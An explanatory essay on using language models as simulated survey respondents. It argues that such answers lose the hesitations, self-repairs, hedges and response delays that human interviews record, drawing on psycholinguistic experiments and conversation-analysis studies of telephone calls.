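# What simulated respondents lose when language models stand in for human participants

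## Simulated respondents and the parts of an answer they may leave out

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers questions as a particular person or kind of person would. Language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing. Researchers, market-research firms and AI developers now use simulated respondents to fill in questionnaires, choose between products and play the customer in tests of other AI systems. A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents that matches a human sample on characteristics such as age, sex and political party. A digital twin is a simulated respondent based on detailed data about one real person, such as an interview or past answers.

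By October 2026, there were several well-funded start-ups and hundreds of research papers on silicon samples, according to *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026). Recht admitted to being somewhat baffled about why anyone thought silicon samples were a good idea. The question for all of this work is validity, or how far a measurement supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

### From persona to data file

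Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, print a complete example of how to make a simulated respondent. They built one from the record of each of 14,000 people who had answered the European Social Survey, a survey of attitudes in 28 countries. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, opens with a persona, a description of the person the model is to answer as. The persona in their example describes a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town, with 14 years of education, a job, a household of three and an income she can cope on. Another 21 lines list her values, with caring for nature, for instance, rated "like me".

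The model is then asked how worried she is about climate change, with five options from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried". The last instruction is to return the exact wording of the chosen option, with no other text or punctuation. A small program matches the reply to the list and writes a number into the data file, or records a missing answer if the reply fits no option. Missing answers almost never occurred. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a usable reply 209,982 times out of 210,000, and GPT-5-mini failed once.

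Now suppose an interviewer asks the woman herself the same question, with the options numbered one to five on a card. She pauses, then says, "Uh, three, no, two, I think," and the interviewer types a 2. That record leaves out her disfluencies, or breaks in the flow of speech. Linguists use the term for pauses, restarts, fillers such as "uh", which fill a delay in speech, and self-repairs such as "three, no, two", in which speakers correct themselves mid-utterance. The record also leaves out "I think", a hedge that weakens her commitment to the answer. These details may tell a listener how certain she is and what her stance is, meaning the position she takes towards the question, such as reluctance or doubt.

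| Part of the answer | Simulated respondent | Person, interviewer types the code | Person, interview on tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final choice | In the file | In the file | In the file |
| "Three", then withdrawn | Prompt rules it out | Lost | On the tape |
| "Uh" and "I think" | Prompt rules them out | Lost | On the tape |
| Delay before speaking | Computing time only | Lost, unless software logs it | On the tape |

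Some of this loss comes from the design of the prompt rather than the model's abilities. A reply that changed from three to two would have failed the matching rules and been recorded as missing. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and nearly equal probabilities for two options look a little like doubt. But Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, cautions that this kind of confidence may not mean the same thing as a person's own report of confidence.

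### What each use needs from a participant

Simulated people have three common uses. One is preference elicitation, or finding out what people want or would choose, such as a candidate, a shampoo, or the better of two chatbot replies. This requires participants whose answers fall in the same proportions as the population's. It also requires some indication of how firmly people hold their preferences, because a company that learns 60% of customers like a product will want to know whether they would still like it next month.

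In user simulation, a model called the user simulator plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system under test. An assistant that books flights, for example, has to cope with customers who leave out the date, misread a question or change their minds halfway. The simulator therefore has to behave like these customers over many turns. If it states a complete request in one sentence, it gives the assistant an easier test than most customers would.

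Red-teaming is the deliberate probing of an AI system to find harmful or faulty behaviour, before or after release. Simulated attackers' resemblance to real people matters less here, because if one gets a system to produce dangerous instructions, the failure is real whether or not any person would have typed the same words. The red team needs varied attacks, including ones the designers did not foresee. Resemblance becomes important again when the team wants to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter the failure.

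### How people arrive at an answer

A bare code leaves out whatever went on before the person said "two". The psychologist Roger Tourangeau divided the respondent's task into four steps: understand the question, recall the relevant facts, judge them, and report an answer. His account appears in *Background Papers*, a collection by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, written for a project that brought cognitive scientists and survey researchers together.

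Tourangeau's example is a question about whether the respondent has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. She may misunderstand "two weeks" as this calendar week and the one before. She may recall two similar visits as one. She may remember a visit but misjudge whether it fell inside the period. At the last step, she may leave out a visit that embarrasses her, or invent one to avoid disappointing the interviewer. People do not always go through the steps in order, and some pick an answer before the interviewer has finished reading. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judged that the scheme still generated useful research, though it neglects motivation and the social side of an interview.

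A delay or a self-repair can come from any of the four steps. The Polish woman may have misread the card, or she may have thought first of last summer's heat and then of her heating bill. Her "no, two" shows that she revised her answer, but not which step led her to revise it.

With opinions there is a further difficulty, since the respondent may have no ready-made answer to recall. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, started from an awkward fact about reliability, which is how far the same person gives the same answer when asked again. In two typical examples from 1980, only 45% to 55% of Americans repeated their answer to a political question after six months, and about 30% could have done so by chance. One school of thought held that many people have no opinion and choose almost at random to be polite. Another held that people have stable true attitudes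 which survey questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman rejected both and proposed three axioms:

1. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. A consideration is any reason for favouring one side.
2. People answer by averaging across the considerations that are salient at that moment.
3. Which considerations come to mind is partly a matter of chance, and those a person has thought about recently are more likely to come up.

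A simple example shows how this produces unstable answers. Suppose a person has ten considerations about public spending, six in favour and four against. Any three are equally likely to come to mind, and she answers with the majority of those three. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 40 contain at least two reasons against, so she will answer "against" one time in three even though her views have not changed. If two interviews are far enough apart for her answers to be independent, those answers will match with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%.

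The evidence came from a 1987 pilot study that interviewed people twice, a month apart, and asked them what had gone through their minds. Between 36% and 48% of people, depending on the issue, showed some ambivalence when the probes came after their answer, compared with about 75% when the probes came first and made them think harder. The direction of people's remarks also correlated with their answers, at about 0.70 when the remarks came afterwards and 0.40 when they came first. The lower correlation is perhaps safer because people may tailor their reasons to an answer they have just given, although Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to coding errors. They also concede that such correlations do not prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

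If an answer is an average over conflicting reasons, some of the conflict should be audible as hesitation. Zaller and Feldman draw on the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, whose long interviews showed that people with room to talk "shade, modulate, deny, retract, or just grind to a halt in frustration". But a person can also contradict an earlier answer with complete conviction. One teacher in the pilot study emphatically wanted more government spending in May, because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts, because government was too big, and did not mention schools. A fluent reply is therefore no guarantee of a stable opinion. Survey interviews provide evidence on how well a hesitant reply predicts an unreliable one.

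### Two kinds of loss

A silicon sample can get the distribution of answers wrong. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) distinguishes studies that compare each simulated answer with the corresponding person's answer from studies that compare the overall spread of answers to a question. A sample can do well on one test and badly on the other. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models, simulated answers clustered near the middle of the scale where people had strongly agreed or disagreed. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found the opposite error, with simulated respondents exaggerating the differences between demographic groups.

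A silicon sample may also lack evidence about how each respondent reached the answer. Survey methodologists call such evidence paradata. According to the glossary entry *Paradata*, Couper introduced the term in 1998, and it now covers time stamps, keystrokes and interviewers' observations. Delays and disfluencies are also paradata.

A sample can have the right distribution of answers but no paradata, such as hesitations. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 60 in favour of a policy and 40 against. Everyone in the first group answers immediately, but half of the supporters in the second stumble before saying yes. The two data files are identical. If stumbling marks a weakly held opinion, a campaign against the policy has much more to gain in the second group. Conversely, prompting a model to add some "uh"s would not correct an inaccurate estimate of 60% support.

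Suchecki and Florès found that asking a model the same questions repeatedly produced little of the variation seen among real people with the same profile. They put 15 questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas, and the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the personas left unexplained. That human variation includes both lasting differences between people and passing changes of mind, so the figure does not isolate the wavering that Zaller and Feldman describe.

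### What the human study kept

A person who fills in a web form also leaves no fillers, such as "uh", or spoken self-repairs, so their absence can't always be attributed to simulation. Researchers can set up the form to log how long each page took and whether the person changed an answer. Otherwise, the form produces only a code for the answer, as the matching program does for a simulated respondent.

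A fair comparison therefore depends on whether people in the human study typed or spoke, and on what the researchers kept. If a simulated respondent replaces a typed survey that saved only the answers, no spoken cues are lost, and the distribution of answers is what needs checking. Replacing a recorded interview loses a good deal more. Many comparisons are muddled on this point. Suchecki and Florès took questions written for interviewers with showcards, reworded them for self-completion, and compared the model's codes with human codes. Their results are evidence about the distribution of answers but not about hesitation, because neither side of the comparison contains any. Even with a typed survey, though, researchers who doubt an answer can ask the person about it later, while a simulated respondent has no earlier act of answering to ask about.

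### The dispute over substitution

Advocates of simulated respondents cite cost and speed, since a model returns in minutes what fieldwork takes weeks to collect. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, give hard-to-reach groups as another reason to use them. Gallup, the polling company, built simulated respondents from about 1,000 in-depth interviews and found the early distributions of answers close enough to human ones to continue the research, though it will not use them for published population estimates. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes how earlier simulations, called silicon samples, reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys. In Pew Research Center's trial, however, digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, as Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

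The fullest case against substitution is Lin's critique, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, which appeared in the journal *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*. It lists these errors:

1. Equating the prediction of text with human intelligence.
2. Treating a model as the average human, when its training text over-represents some groups and later training rewards helpfulness.
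3. Taking a match in answers as an explanation of how people think. A digital and a mechanical clock tell the same time.
4. Attributing a mind to the model.
5. Treating a label such as "Black woman" as if it fixed a person's views.
6. Putting model data in the place of human evidence.

These do not all matter equally to every user. A pollster who only wants to forecast an election can ignore what a model is if its forecasts are accurate. The sixth is harder to avoid, because only human answers can show whether the simulated ones are accurate, and collecting them reduces the savings. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) offers statistical correction as a partial solution, using some human answers to estimate and remove the error in simulated ones.

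Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, attributes much of the disagreement to different standards of proof. Optimists accept matching outputs, while sceptics also want to know about the process behind them. Pew Research Center objects that the point of polling is to ask real people what they think, and greater accuracy would not remove that objection.

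## Laboratory experiments on fillers and self-repairs

Leaving "uh" and "three, no, two" out of a data file matters only if they carry information about the answer. Psychologists have tested this, mostly by asking people trivia questions and comparing how they answered with how sure they were. People tend to hesitate more when they are unsure, and listeners notice. But people also hesitate for other reasons, so a researcher can't assume that an "uh" means the respondent was unsure.

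### The parts of a self-repair

The psycholinguist Willem Levelt published an influential analysis of self-repair in 1983, and many researchers now use terms from Elizabeth Shriberg's 1994 dissertation. The reparandum is the wording the speaker takes back. The interregnum is the break that follows, which can contain silence, a filler, or an expression such as "I mean" or "sorry". The repair is the new wording.

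Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, give an example from recorded British conversation: "so I went round to Jackie, uh, to uh Pam, at the hospital". It breaks down like this:

| Part | Words |
|---|---|
| Reparandum | to Jackie |
| Interregnum | uh |
| Repair | to uh Pam |

The speaker repeats "to" before giving the right name, which shows the listener where the new words fit. Clark and Fox Tree follow Levelt in holding that even if the first wording is an error, the speaker replaces it according to the rules of the language.

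Levelt also proposed that people catch their mistakes by listening to themselves and comparing what they hear with what they meant, and that they stop as soon as they detect a problem (summarised in Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues, 2025, *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*). Often only the wording is wrong. The person who visited Pam, for example, presumably knew whom they had visited. Other speakers in the same British recordings stop to fix a mispronunciation of "religions", or to replace "got" with "persuaded".

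A repair like "three, no, two" is more interesting to a survey researcher because both numbers are possible answers. The respondent may have considered answering "three", or it may have been a slip of the tongue. There is little experimental evidence on this kind of repair. Repairs of any kind are rare (speakers in Yılmaz and colleagues' experiment made fewer than one per 200 words), and research on certainty has concentrated on fillers and delays.

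### Feeling of knowing

This line of work began with the experiment in Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark's *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993). Smith and Clark asked 25 students 40 questions each in conversation, such as "In which sport is the Stanley Cup awarded?" Every correct answer was a single word, so the students had no sentence to plan, and a delay was more likely to come from searching their memory.

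The students then rated their "feeling of knowing" for each question, or how strongly they felt they would recognise the correct answer if they saw it. Finally, they took a multiple-choice test on the same questions. The psychologist J. T. Hart introduced this measure in 1965. Its advantage is that it also works when a person has given no answer.

Students with a weaker feeling of knowing took longer to answer, used more fillers, added more hedges such as "I guess", and more often ended on a rising pitch. Clark and Fox Tree report that the average time from the end of the question to the answer was 2.23 seconds when the student used no filler, 2.65 seconds with "uh" and 8.83 seconds with "um".

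When students said they didn't know, the pattern reversed. The weaker their feeling of knowing, the faster they said so. This makes sense because someone who has never heard of the Stanley Cup can admit it at once, while someone with the answer on the tip of their tongue will search for it before giving up.

A group at Tilburg University repeated the experiment on film. *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues, 2003) describes the adult study, which had 20 speakers and 800 responses. Krahmer and Swerts added 21 children aged seven and eight in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech* (2005). Assistants who did not know the speakers' ratings marked each response for fillers, delays, pitch and facial expressions. The table gives the speakers' average feeling-of-knowing rating, where 0 means "I will absolutely not recognise the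 answer" and 1 means "I definitely will".

| Response | Cue | Adults, cue present | Adults, cue absent | Children, cue present | Children, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Filler | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Answer | Delay | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Answer | High final pitch | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| "Don't know" | Filler | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| "Don't know" | Delay | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

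All the adult differences are statistically significant, but for the children only the differences in delay and pitch before an answer are. Surprisingly, fillers were much less informative for children than for adults, perhaps because children of this age have not yet learned to use them as adults do.

Adults who said "uh" before answering were still fairly confident, at 0.81. Most of the questions were easy (they got 72% right), and a filler lowered a high rating only a little. The effect on "don't know" responses was larger and in the opposite direction, although those averages come from only 9 adults for fillers and 12 for delays. Counting "uh"s without noting whether an answer or a "don't know" follows therefore mixes two opposite effects. An interviewer who records "um, no, I don't know" and "no idea" with the same code also loses information, since the first person probably came closer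 to an answer.

Feeling of knowing differs slightly from confidence in an answer one has just given, and Yılmaz and colleagues measured both. They showed 50 Turkish speakers 40 questions, such as "How many eyes do bees have?", and asked for a feeling-of-knowing rating straight away. Each person then saw four possible answers, thought aloud, chose one, and rated their confidence in it. The amount of disfluency did not predict the feeling-of-knowing rating or whether the answer was correct. It did predict lower confidence in the answer, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in disfluency was associated with a drop of about 0.08 points on a four-point scale.

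The apparent conflict with the earlier results may come from the very different task. Participants gave their feeling of knowing before they had searched their memories, and then spoke about 37 words per question instead of one. Around 80% of the disfluencies were silent pauses, some as short as a fifth of a second, and 96% of the responses contained at least one disfluency. People pause constantly when they think aloud, so I would not expect such pauses to indicate doubt as strongly as an eight-second wait before "hockey".

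Yılmaz and colleagues also suggest that cause and effect may run the other way, with people trusting their answer less because they hear themselves stumble. Their data can't show whether this happens, because nobody controlled how much the speakers stumbled.

### What listeners pick up

If hesitation goes with doubt, a listener could use it to judge how sure someone is. Brennan and Williams (1995) tested this in three experiments in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*. They first repeated Smith and Clark's study, then played the recorded responses to listeners, who judged how much each speaker knew (the "feeling of another's knowing" in the title). Listeners gave lower ratings to slow answers and to answers with rising intonation, but correctly gave higher ratings to slow admissions of ignorance.

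The third experiment is the most convincing because Brennan and Williams edited the recordings. Listeners rated answers higher after a one-second delay than after a five-second delay, but rated "don't know" higher after the longer delay. They also rated answers lower after a pause with a filler than after a silent pause, which suggests that listeners respond to the "uh" as well as to the wait.

At Tilburg, Swerts and colleagues gave 120 students 60 clips from their film. A third of the students heard only the sound, a third saw only the picture, and a third had both. The students rated each speaker's certainty from 1 to 7.

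| What the students had | Speaker had been sure | Speaker had been unsure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 4.43 | 2.90 | 1.53 |
| Sound only | 4.89 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| Both | 5.05 | 2.37 | 2.69 |

Students could tell the two groups apart even with the sound off. Swerts and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because students could see how long each person waited before speaking. The researchers also picked clips from the top and bottom of each speaker's ratings, which makes the task easier than judging middling answers.

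Krahmer and Swerts showed clips of sure and unsure speakers to 80 new judges, who rated them on a scale from 0 to 1. Adult judges gave sure and unsure adults average ratings of 0.79 and 0.32. Their ratings of sure and unsure children were closer together, at 0.70 and 0.44. Child judges also saw less of a difference between sure and unsure adults than adult judges did, rating them 0.66 and 0.47.

Listeners can also perceive doubt that a speaker doesn't have. In *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, Avcı, Özer and colleagues showed people videos of speakers giving directions, and in a second study used an actress to control the wording and intonation. In both studies, viewers judged disfluent speakers less knowledgeable. The actress was performing her disfluencies, so viewers were reacting to how she spoke, not to a real gap in her knowledge. A language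 model that adds "uh" to a reply could presumably seem less knowledgeable too.

### Words or symptoms

Researchers disagree about what an "uh" is. Levelt thought it showed that a speaker had just run into trouble, but that otherwise it "doesn't seem to mean anything. It is a symptom." Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are English words that speakers choose as they choose other words, using "uh" to announce a minor delay and "um" a major one.

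Clark and Fox Tree's main evidence is the London–Lund corpus, a collection of conversations recorded among British adults, mostly academics, between 1961 and 1976. They counted 3,904 fillers from speakers who did not know they were being recorded. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time, and the pauses after "um" were more than twice as long. Stretching the sound into "uuuh", by contrast, mostly went with a delay that had already begun. They conclude that "um" is not just a long "uh".

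The difference also appeared in answering machine messages, where a delay followed "um" 69% of the time and "uh" 33% of the time. Clark and Fox Tree cite these messages as evidence against an older theory that people say "uh" to stop others from interrupting, since nobody can interrupt a recorded message.

Clark and Fox Tree hold that anything else a filler conveys comes from the situation. One woman in the corpus, who has just been interviewed, says that she now has to see "the uh", and the interviewer supplies "Tutor to Women Students". Clark and Fox Tree take her "uh" as an invitation to finish the sentence. But the example fits the rival view just as well, because she may have forgotten the title and the interviewer may have been helping her.

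There are three more serious objections:

- In 2005, Daniel O'Connell and Sabine Kowal measured the pauses in six media interviews with Hillary Clinton. In most cases no silence followed either filler, and the pauses after "uh" and "um" overlapped almost completely in length. They blamed the disagreement on method, because the London–Lund coders had judged pauses by ear. Then again, a politician with years of media training is hardly a typical speaker.
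- Brennan and Williams found no support for a difference in meaning between "uh" and "um" among their listeners.
- In 2012, Ian Finlayson and Martin Corley compared people talking to a partner with people talking alone. If fillers are messages, people should use more of them when somebody is there to receive them. The partner did affect which names people chose for pictures, but they were no more disfluent in dialogue.

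The last result seems the hardest for Clark and Fox Tree to explain, though people could still be signaling out of habit. The longer delays after "um" don't show whether it is a signal or a symptom, since a symptom could also vary with the size of the speaker's problem.

Researchers can use fillers to judge how sure someone is, whether or not the speaker meant to say them, as long as unsure people produce them more often. If 20 of 100 answers are unsure, and people say "uh" before half of the unsure answers and a fifth of the sure ones, then 26 answers have an "uh", and 10 of those (38%) are unsure. Among the 74 answers without one, only 14% are unsure. The "uh" is therefore informative even though most of the people who said it were sure.

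The dispute matters more when a speaker has a reason to hide doubt. If fillers are words, a job applicant can choose to leave them out, so a fluent answer is weaker evidence of how sure the applicant is. Fillers should be harder to suppress if they are symptoms.

### Effects on comprehension

Fillers also change how listeners process the words that come next. In 2007, Martin Corley, Lucy MacGregor and David Donaldson recorded electrical activity from listeners' scalps while they heard sentences that ended in a predictable or an unpredictable word. Unpredictable words normally produce a larger N400, a response about 400 milliseconds after a word begins that reflects how hard the word is to fit into its context. This difference was smaller when the speaker said "er" before the word. In a later memory test, listeners were more likely to recognise words that had followed an "er".

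One explanation is that listeners have learned when speakers tend to hesitate. Barr (2010), in *The Role of Fillers*, reviews evidence that after a disfluency, people expect the speaker to mention something hard to describe, such as an object that is new to the conversation or has no common name. Bailey and Ferreira (2007) similarly argue that speakers often hesitate just before a complex phrase, so a filler can help the listener predict the structure of the sentence.

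None of these expectations concern the speaker's confidence. A person may be completely sure what an odd-looking object looks like and still need a moment to find the words for it. Badaya, in a thesis on disfluency and comprehension, also cites studies linking fillers to listeners' impressions of deception as well as uncertainty.

### How often people are disfluent

A common estimate for spoken English is six disfluencies per 100 words. Heather Bortfeld and colleagues found about the same rate in 2001, in conversations where one person, the director, described pictures for a partner to identify. Older speakers were only slightly more disfluent than younger ones. Role and topic had clearer effects. Directors were more disfluent than their partners, and rates were higher when the pictures were abstract shapes instead of photographs of children. Directing the task and discussing abstract shapes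 both make speech harder to plan, which again has little to do with doubt.

Filler counts also depend on the setting and on what researchers include. Clark and Fox Tree's totals come to about 2.3 fillers per 100 words in the British conversations, 2.9 in a large set of American telephone calls, and 6.4 on answering machines. "Uh" made up 84% of the fillers in the American calls but only 54% in the British conversations. A rule that treats "um" as a sign of serious trouble might therefore need adjusting for different populations.

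Individuals differ even more. The speakers in Yılmaz and colleagues' experiment ranged from fewer than 0.2 fillers per 100 words to more than 9, so an "uh" that is unusual for one speaker can be routine for another. It is safer to compare a person's hesitation on one question with their hesitation on others, as Smith and Clark and the Tilburg group did.

### From trivia to opinions

Nearly all the evidence on certainty comes from questions with a right answer. In *Trouble in Mind*, Barr writes that people may hesitate because they can't recall a word, lack confidence in what they are about to claim, or need time to plan a complicated sentence. One-word answers remove most of the planning, but a hesitation could still come from either of the other two causes. A student who knows which sport it is but can't recall the word "hockey" may sound much like one who is guessing.

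People hesitate over opinion questions for a different mix of reasons than over trivia questions. When the options are printed on a card, the respondent has little need to search for a word. Her hesitation could still come from any of Tourangeau's four steps, and we can't tell which from trivia experiments.

The example in Clark and Fox Tree closest to an opinion question is a host offering a guest vermouth, whisky or wine. The guest replies, "Uh, oh dear." She is still making up her mind, not trying to remember a fact, so a multiple-choice test couldn't show that she chose wrongly. To find out whether her hesitation means anything, a researcher would have to offer her the same drinks again.

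## Hedges and delays in recorded talk and writing

A guest who answers an offer of drinks with "uh, oh dear" may be undecided, embarrassed or polite. Trivia experiments can't separate these possibilities, because answering a trivia question doesn't call for politeness. Linguists who study ordinary talk and writing have a better chance, because they can see who was speaking to whom and what happened next.

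### What a hedge changes

Lakoff argued in *Hedges* (1973) that many everyday sentences are true only to a degree. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had asked people to rank animals by how closely they matched the ideal of a bird. Robins came first, followed by eagles, chickens and penguins, with bats close to the bottom. Lakoff concluded that, for ordinary speakers, "a penguin is a bird" is less true than "a robin is a bird".

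Lakoff made this precise with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. By Lakoff's rough estimate, an American man of 5'7" is tall to degree 0.3, one of 5'9" to degree 0.55, and one of 6'3" to degree 1. The value of "not tall" is 1 minus the value of "tall". A hedge such as "sort of" fits the middle of this range, so "He's sort of tall" is reasonable for the man of 5'9" but odd for the man of 6'3".

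Someone who says "I think he's over six foot" is using a precise category but is unsure whether the man belongs in it. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied how doctors in a large paediatric intensive-care unit talked to each other. They distinguished approximators, which blur the content of a statement, from shields such as "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment to it. Gribanova and Gaidukova, in *Hedging in different types of discourse*, later applied this distinction to interviews and political speeches.

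| Hedge | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximator (adaptor) | Loosens a category | "It's sort of red" |
| Approximator (rounder) | Loosens a number | "It's about 40" |
| Shield (plausibility) | Expresses the speaker's doubt | "I think it's red" |
| Shield (attribution) | Makes someone else responsible | "The nurse says it's red" |

Survey scales capture approximators much better than shields. A respondent who is "sort of worried" about climate change can pick a middle option, which preserves most of her meaning. But if she says "I think I'm very worried", her answer is coded as "very worried" and the "I think" is lost.

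### Doubt, politeness and reluctance

The doctors' hedges showed considerable uncertainty about technical medical matters as well as the emotional and ethical side of their work. But hedges can have other purposes. Salager-Meyer's *I Think That Perhaps You Should* describes three views of why scientists hedge in print: to keep their distance from absolute claims, to state accurately how certain the knowledge is, and to be polite to editors. "This drug may reduce pain" fits all three. A written hedge is unlikely to mean that the writer was momentarily stuck, because writers have time to delete it.

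In conversation, the surrounding talk often shows what a hedge was for. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, print several examples from telephone calls:

- Skip asks Joyce whether Sunday would be all right. She says yes, "as far as I know", and then checks with her husband. Joyce really was missing a fact.
- Bel asks Anne whether she needs any last-minute things for a dinner at Anne's house. Anne replies, "Uhm, no, I don't think so." Nobody is better placed than Anne to know, so she is probably softening a refusal.
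- Margy has asked Emma for help with some bookkeeping, and Emma offers to deal with it after lunch. Margy waits a full second before saying "Well, okay" in a low, flat voice. Emma then asks whether it has to be done now, which suggests that she heard reluctance.

Analysts couldn't settle any of these cases from the words alone. They also need to know what information the speaker had access to and how both people continued the exchange.

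According to an influential 2007 account by the linguist John Du Bois, a person taking a stance evaluates something, positions themselves in relation to it, and aligns to some extent with the other speaker. Margy's "well, okay" does all three, evaluating Emma's plan as tolerable, presenting Margy as unenthusiastic, and giving Emma only partial support. A survey code for "yes" roughly captures the evaluation and very little else.

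### Preferred and dispreferred responses

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk in fine detail, use the word "preference" to refer to social norms about responding, not to what a speaker privately wants. Declining an invitation is normally dispreferred, while accepting is preferred, even if the person accepting dreads going, because it goes along with what the other person has proposed.

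The standard illustration is a telephone call between two women, Rose and Bea. When Rose suggests that Bea come and see her some time, Bea accepts before Rose has finished speaking, saying she would like to. Later Rose invites her for coffee that morning. Bea says "well", calls the offer sweet, says she doesn't think she can make it, and explains that she has placed a newspaper advertisement and must stay near the phone.

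Anita Pomerantz described the same pattern for opinions in 1984. People tend to agree promptly and plainly, but they delay, preface and weaken their disagreements. The pattern reverses when someone criticises themselves, because it is awkward to agree with "I'm a terrible cook".

In one of Pomerantz's examples, a speaker asks whether a place has a good cook. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker adds, "Nothing special?", and the other person says "No." The questioner seems to have taken the silence as bad news and reworded the question so that "no" became the agreeable answer. A record of only the final question and answer would show straightforward agreement.

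### Timing in telephone calls

Kendrick and Torreira tested these generalisations on 195 responses to invitations, offers, requests, suggestions and proposals from a collection of 185 telephone calls. They classed 123 (63%) as acceptances and 72 (37%) as refusals, counting any response without an acceptance as a refusal.

Refusals and acceptances opened differently, as expected. "Well" began 29% of refusals and 5% of acceptances, while "uh" or "um" began 19% of refusals and 6% of acceptances. If a response started with "well", the chance that it was a refusal was 78%. If it had no "well", "uh", "um" or audible breath, the chance was 21%.

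The silences were less informative, because the most common gap before the first word was about a quarter of a second for both acceptances and refusals. Earlier research by Tanya Stivers and colleagues found average gaps of about 75 milliseconds before "yes" answers and 400 before "no" answers. Kendrick and Torreira point out that a few very slow refusals could produce this difference in averages even if most refusals are quick.

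The pattern was clearer when the researchers separated plain responses from qualified or softened ones. They counted an acceptance as qualified if it was conditional, contained words such as "I think" or "maybe", sounded negative, or seemed insufficient to the other person.

| Response | Number | Most common gap | Share after more than 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 87 | 275 ms | 2% |
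| Qualified acceptance | 36 | 500 ms | 25% |
| Softened or indirect refusal | 54 | 325 ms | 31.5% |
| Flat refusal | 18 | Slight overlap with the request | None after 800 ms |

These percentages imply that about 29 responses came after more than 700 milliseconds. Eighteen were refusals, nine were qualified acceptances, and two were plain acceptances. A long gap was therefore a better sign of reservations than of refusal. It raised the chance of a refusal from 37% to 62%, and the chance of anything other than a plain acceptance from 55% to 93%. A short gap did little to rule out a refusal, since three-quarters of refusals came sooner than 700 milliseconds.

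The measured delay also depends on when timing stops. If it includes "well" and "um", the most common delay is about 300 milliseconds before an acceptance and about 600 before a refusal. Software that stops timing at the first sound would miss this difference.

### Where people look

Kendrick and Holler (2017), in *Gaze Direction Signals Response Preference in Conversation*, recorded seven conversations of about 20 minutes, each between three friends or acquaintances wearing eye-tracking glasses. They analysed 184 answers to yes/no questions. They counted an answer as preferred if it matched the grammar of the question, so the preferred answer to "Were you ever homesick?" is "no" because of the word "ever".

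People looked away from the questioner in 82% of dispreferred answers and 40% of preferred ones. When they looked away, about half of their answers were dispreferred, compared with 13% when they kept looking. Adding gap length and audible breaths to a statistical model that used only gaze did not significantly improve its predictions.

Questioners sometimes reword a question before the other person answers. Ann asks Catherine whether she felt at home among the people in a conservative part of the Netherlands. Catherine looks away and rubs her lip. Ann stretches out her last words, then asks instead whether Catherine could find a way of feeling at home. "Not really," Catherine says quietly. There were only six such rewordings, and in each one the questioner had cues besides gaze.

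People also look away when they need time or are about to give a long answer. Dispreferred answers were longer on average (1.7 seconds versus 1.25), but Kendrick and Holler found that preference still helped predict gaze after they controlled for length.

### How listeners interpret a gap

Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006), in *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions*, tested whether listeners hear reluctance in a delay. They made simulated calls between friends in which one person made a request or gave an opinion and the other answered "yeah" or "sure" after a silence of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. Each increase in the silence lowered listeners' ratings of how willing the person was to grant the request or how strongly they agreed with the opinion. The length of the silence and of the answering word affected ratings more than the word's pitch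 did.

In *Neural Sensitivity to Conversational Inter‐Speaker Gaps in the Broad Autism Phenotype* (Neo, Witkowiak and colleagues, 2026), 63 students heard the same recording of "sure" after 200 or 700 milliseconds. On a six-point scale, where higher meant more willing or interested, the average rating was 3.69 after the shorter delay and 3.25 after the longer one.

The inferences listeners made in these experiments may be wrong. Kendrick (2015) analysed 169 turns in which people dealt with a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding, and found that the most common gap was also about 700 milliseconds, so someone who is silent for that long may be about to say "What?" *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* reports that long gaps reduced strangers' feeling of connection but increased it between friends.

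### Two answers with the same code

In another of the telephone calls, Lesley suggests that Ed advertise among teachers. Ed breathes in, says a long "um", pauses, and answers, "Yes, I suppose I could." This counts as an acceptance under Kendrick and Torreira's rules, but most people would doubt that Ed will advertise.

Suppose a market researcher asks two people whether they would pay £5 a month for a meal-planning app. One immediately says "yes". The other waits a second and says, "Well, uh, yeah, I suppose." The researcher enters both answers in the data file as 1, leaving out the second person's pause and hedging.

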